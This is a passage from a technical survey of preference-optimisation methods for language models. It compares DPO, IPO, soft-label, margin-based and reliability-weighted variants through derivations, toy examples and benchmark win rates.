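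Let $g(y)$ be the average of $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ over responses $y'$ from $\mu$. It takes the place of the reward in the earlier rule for the best policy, so $h$ is $(g(y) - g(y'))/\tau$ for any two responses. With IPO, this is

$$h(y, y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau},$$

where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$.

The factor of one half in $D/(2\tau)$ is implicit in this formula's win rates. Suppose only $y$ and $y'$ exist and $\mu$ produces $y$ with probability $m$. A response ties with itself, which counts as half a win, so the win rate of $y$ is $m/2 + (1-m)p$ and that of $y'$ is $m(1-p) + (1-m)/2$. The difference is $p - \tfrac12$, or $D/2$, for any $m$. In Azar and colleagues' example, $y$ always wins and $\mu$ produces each response half the time, so the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4 and $h$ is $1/(2\tau)$.

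With more than two responses, the comparisons with the other responses matter too. In the earlier example, 51% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 99% prefer $b$ to $c$. If $\mu$ produces all three equally often, the win rates are 0.54 for $a$, 0.66 for $b$ and 0.30 for $c$. IPO then favours $b$ over $a$ by $0.12/\tau$, whereas with only $a$ and $b$ it would favour $a$ by $0.01/\tau$.

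Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. Each such set does have some distribution that works. In the example, $a$ comes first if $c$ makes up less than 2.5% of the samples. Under strong stochastic transitivity, no sampling distribution makes IPO reverse the order. But if training is repeated and each round's policy generates the next round's responses, then with some settings the policy can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses when they are strongly transitive.

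Nobody knows the true win rates, so Azar and colleagues replace their difference with a single label, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. This looks wrong for any individual pair, because the label's average is $p(y \succ y')$ and not a difference in win rates. It works on average over all pairs, because $h$ is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$ and both responses are independent draws from $\mu$. Each stored triple then enters the loss twice, with a target of $1/\tau$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. If $h$ is the value for the winner over the loser,

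$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This is the loss from the single-pair case. For each pair alone, it is lowest at $h = D/(2\tau)$, but the values of $h$ have to add up along chains of responses, so they can't all equal $D/(2\tau)$. The difference in win rates gives the best fit overall.

### When a few labels look unanimous

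If $y$ is preferred to $y'$ in every label for a pair, DPO's optimal policy never produces $y'$, however large the KL penalty coefficient $\tau$ is. Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples of them often are, as in the earlier example where a true probability of 0.8 is estimated as 1. When each pair has only one label, the labels are unanimous for every pair.

When $\tau = 1$, the reference policy is evenly split, and the true preference probability is 0.8, DPO's best policy gives $y'$ 20% of the time. If the sampled preferences are unanimous, that share falls to zero. Under IPO, the same sampling error lowers it from 43% to 38%.

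Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with no prompt and three possible responses. One dataset compared each pair once, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$, and $a$ beating $c$. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds. At every $\tau$ they tried, the DPO policy ended up always giving $a$, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. With $\tau = 1$, IPO's exact solution gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

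A second dataset was meant to show what happens to a response, $c$, that never wins. DPO drove the probability of $c$ to zero at every $\tau$, and IPO did not. The dataset as printed is probably a misprint, because it contains only $a$ beating $b$ and $b$ beating $a$, which together would not cause either method to change the probability of $c$ relative to the others.

In a third test, with four responses, partly cyclic preferences and $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured $y_4$, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured $y_1$, which beats $y_2$ 99% of the time but loses to each of $y_3$ and $y_4$ 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 99% win rate, but that can't be the whole explanation. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards rank the responses by average win rate, and $y_4$ has the highest, so a fully trained DPO policy should also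 favour it.

The infinite target also matters less if training stops well before reaching it. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can restrain DPO, but they add that RLHF is also protected by its separate reward model. Unanimous labels would push that model's rewards towards infinity too, but regularisation makes the model underfit, so its rewards stay moderate and the policy stays near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

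The constant $\tau$ also affects how quickly DPO approaches its target. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that $\tau$ sets the scale of both the preferences and the optimisation. With $\tau = 0.1$ instead of 1, the target for a 99% preference rises from 4.6 to 46, but the loss is only a tenth as steep at the start of training.

When $h$ is small, DPO and IPO behave similarly. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats both as ways of classifying winners and losers, DPO with a logistic loss and IPO with a squared loss. Near the reference policy, all the smooth losses in this family are approximately squared losses. In a controlled experiment and a summarisation task, the variants performed similarly once the penalty was tuned separately for each.

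Larger benchmarks don't clearly favour IPO either. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs made up of the best and worst of five responses, as picked by a reward model. Each pair therefore had a single label that looked certain, which is the case where DPO should be most vulnerable to overfitting. On AlpacaEval 2.0, IPO's length-adjusted win rate with Llama-3-8B was 38.3%, against 46.8% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, IPO was slightly ahead, at 24.0% against 22.5%. The overfitting argument correctly describes where DPO would end up if its loss were fully optimised, but training may stop before that point.

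### Soft labels as targets or as weights

A soft label gives DPO a finite target. With a label of 0.7, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\tau h) = 0.7$. DPO with soft labels is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. The corresponding version of IPO has the target $(2\hat p - 1)/(2\tau)$ for a soft label $\hat p$, where $2\hat p - 1$ is the estimated preference gap.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) classifies cDPO and DPO as the same objective and IPO as a different one. This classification depends on whether two objectives lead to the same ordering of responses, and doesn't capture whether $h$ is finite or infinite.

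*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that matching the soft label may be the wrong goal. Its main method, geometric DPO, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,(2\hat p - 1)\,h\big).$$

The estimated gap is used here as a weight, not a target. A pair labelled 0.5 has no effect on training, whereas cDPO would push its $h$ back to zero. A pair labelled 0.55 initially has a tenth of the effect of a pair with a unanimous label. But for any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so the best $h$ for an isolated pair is still infinite.

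The paper illustrates the difference with 100 possible responses whose true reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The 500,000 training examples clustered around the 20th and the 70th. cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy was most likely to give responses from the low-reward cluster, because they were common in the data. DPO and geometric DPO moved probability to the high-reward region. This is weaker evidence against learning preferences accurately than it seems, because a smaller KL penalty would also have moved the peak of cDPO's policy.

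The language-model experiments used soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L for summaries, dialogues and plans. Geometric averaging consistently improved on the baselines, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. cDPO did poorly on such data.

These methods need more than one binary label per pair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human votes, judges and reward models as sources of soft labels. With a single binary label per pair, the paper's robust loss reduces exactly to ordinary DPO.

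### Target margins

A target margin $\gamma$ changes the DPO loss for a triple to

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma),$$

where $\Delta = \tau h$ is the reward gap that the policy implies between winner and loser. The margin also changes the best reward gap. With $\gamma = 1$, the best $\Delta$ stays at zero for an evenly split pair, rises from 0.41 to 0.73 for a 60% preference, and rises from 4.60 to 5.59 for a 99% preference. The sigmoid of the reward gap then overstates the preference probability, and the target for a unanimous pair is still infinite.

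*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting one target margin for all pairs. IPO's squared loss penalises margins above the target as well as below it, which strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true reward gap and weakens it for pairs with a large one.

Sun, Wu and colleagues give each pair its own margin, which grows with the reward gap the model already assigns. They added these margins to SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over a response's length. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%. Setting margins this way risks strengthening the model's existing preferences, including mistaken ones.

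Annotators' own statements of strength are an independent source of margins. In September 2026, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combined them with a learned scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. For a stated strength $k$ and a constant $c$, their two losses are

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)} - ck\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - ck}{q(x)}\right).$$

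If the margin $ck$ is 1 and the scale is 2, the first loss requires a reward gap of 2. The second still requires a gap of 1, but changes less steeply around that point.

Most prompts in the data had only one distinct pair of responses, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison can't determine a prompt's scale. They therefore trained five preliminary policies, each without a fifth of the prompts, and compared the reward gaps on the omitted prompts with the stated strengths. They then trained a small network to predict the scale, between ½ and 2, from features of the prompt. A third method combined the second loss with an average over each response's length.

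Llama-3.1-8B was trained on HelpSteer3. On 800 prompts, a reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed scale, with strength margins | 54.8% |
| Learned scale, first loss | 53.3% |
| Learned scale, second loss | 55.8% |
| Fixed scale, averaged over length | 56.6% |
| Learned scale, averaged over length | 65.3% |
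| SimPO | 58.9% |

Strength margins alone helped only a little. The learned scale also helped only a little until the method averaged over length as well. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the fixed-scale version and 16.4% for DPO. The main results come from one random seed, and the preliminary policies add considerably to the compute needed for training.

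Khorasani and colleagues also note that the scale may reflect difficult tasks, unclear prompts or errors in the preliminary policies, not just annotator noise. They prove that in the version without length averaging, variation in response length alone can give two prompts different scales. They also tested Sun, Wu and colleagues' self-adjusting margins with DPO on the 8B model and found no gain, with a win rate of 49.8% on the 800 prompts.

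### Weighting labels by a bounded agreement

The reliability-weighted DPO of Luo and colleagues, from October 2026, uses both scales. It trains the policy with a logistic loss but decides how far to trust each label from the policy's implied preference gap. That gap is $\tanh(d/2)$ by the identity given earlier, where $d$ is the implied reward gap. Let $m$ be this value with a positive sign if the policy agrees with the label and a negative sign if it disagrees. A label with weight $w$ then has probability

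$$\tfrac12 + \left(w - \tfrac12\right)m.$$

As before, a weight of 1 keeps the label and a weight of 0 reverses it. Because $m$ can't go below −1, extreme disagreements count about the same as strong ones.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. Before computing $m$ for the weights, the method divides the reward gaps by a robust measure of their spread, since the gaps usually grow during training. In the language-model experiment, a label kept its full weight on the first pass unless the policy contradicted it by more than 0.85 times this measure. A label with $m = -0.8$ would drop to a weight of 0.64. The settings kept every weight above one half, so the method reduced the influence of suspicious labels without reversing them.

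Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, after reversing a random share of the labels. A reward model compared the resulting models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained on the original labels. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three seeds. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes the loss for each label with the loss for the reversed label.

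| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

The weights were only moderately good at finding reversed labels, flagging 30% to 31% of them and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over reversed and correct labels and did equally well. The improvement in win rate therefore probably doesn't depend on identifying reversed labels, and may come from a more general restraint on labels that are hard for the policy to fit.

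A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can estimate each annotator's reliability instead. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for the 227 annotators in MultiPref's training data. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 over that of ordinary DPO, from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

### Whether trained policies reproduce the preferences

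A simple test of a trained policy is its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four models scored 40% to 42% before adjustment for length and 53% to 54% after it. Length matters because longer responses usually have lower probabilities, yet people often prefer them.

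They also calculated how accurate each model would be if training had reached the optimum. The formula, which is the DPO result for a single pair, multiplies the reference policy's odds by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\tau$. For the same four models, the typical ideal accuracy was 93% to 99% without the length adjustment. These figures are generous because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a nearly certain preference.

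Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one. With $\tau = 0.1$, perfect DPO training on a 60% preference multiplies the preferred response's odds by only 58, so it remains less likely. A 70% preference would reverse the order. For an isolated pair, IPO with the same $\tau$ can multiply the odds by at most 148, so it couldn't reverse the order even if everyone preferred that response.

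Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the policy widened the gaps on pairs it already ranked correctly.

DPO can succeed at its own task and still have low ranking accuracy, because its loss depends on $h$, the change from the reference policy, and $h$ can be positive for a response that remains the less likely of the two. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore measure how often $h$ has the right sign. They show that this accuracy is below the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage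 points of the best. A larger network can reduce the excess loss, but only to a certain limit if no set of scores fits the preferences.

The sign of $h$ is the fairer test of whether a policy has learned the preferences in its data. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues rightly note that users receive responses drawn from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference. Both measures also ignore the size of $h$, so, like a reward model's accuracy, they can be high even when the implied preference probabilities are badly wrong.

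A correct $h$ doesn't guarantee better responses. It fixes only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so both can become less likely while probability moves to responses that nobody has compared. In Chen, Malladi and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The two measures also diverged for Luo and colleagues, whose method raised the win rate but slightly lowered accuracy on correctly labelled preferences.
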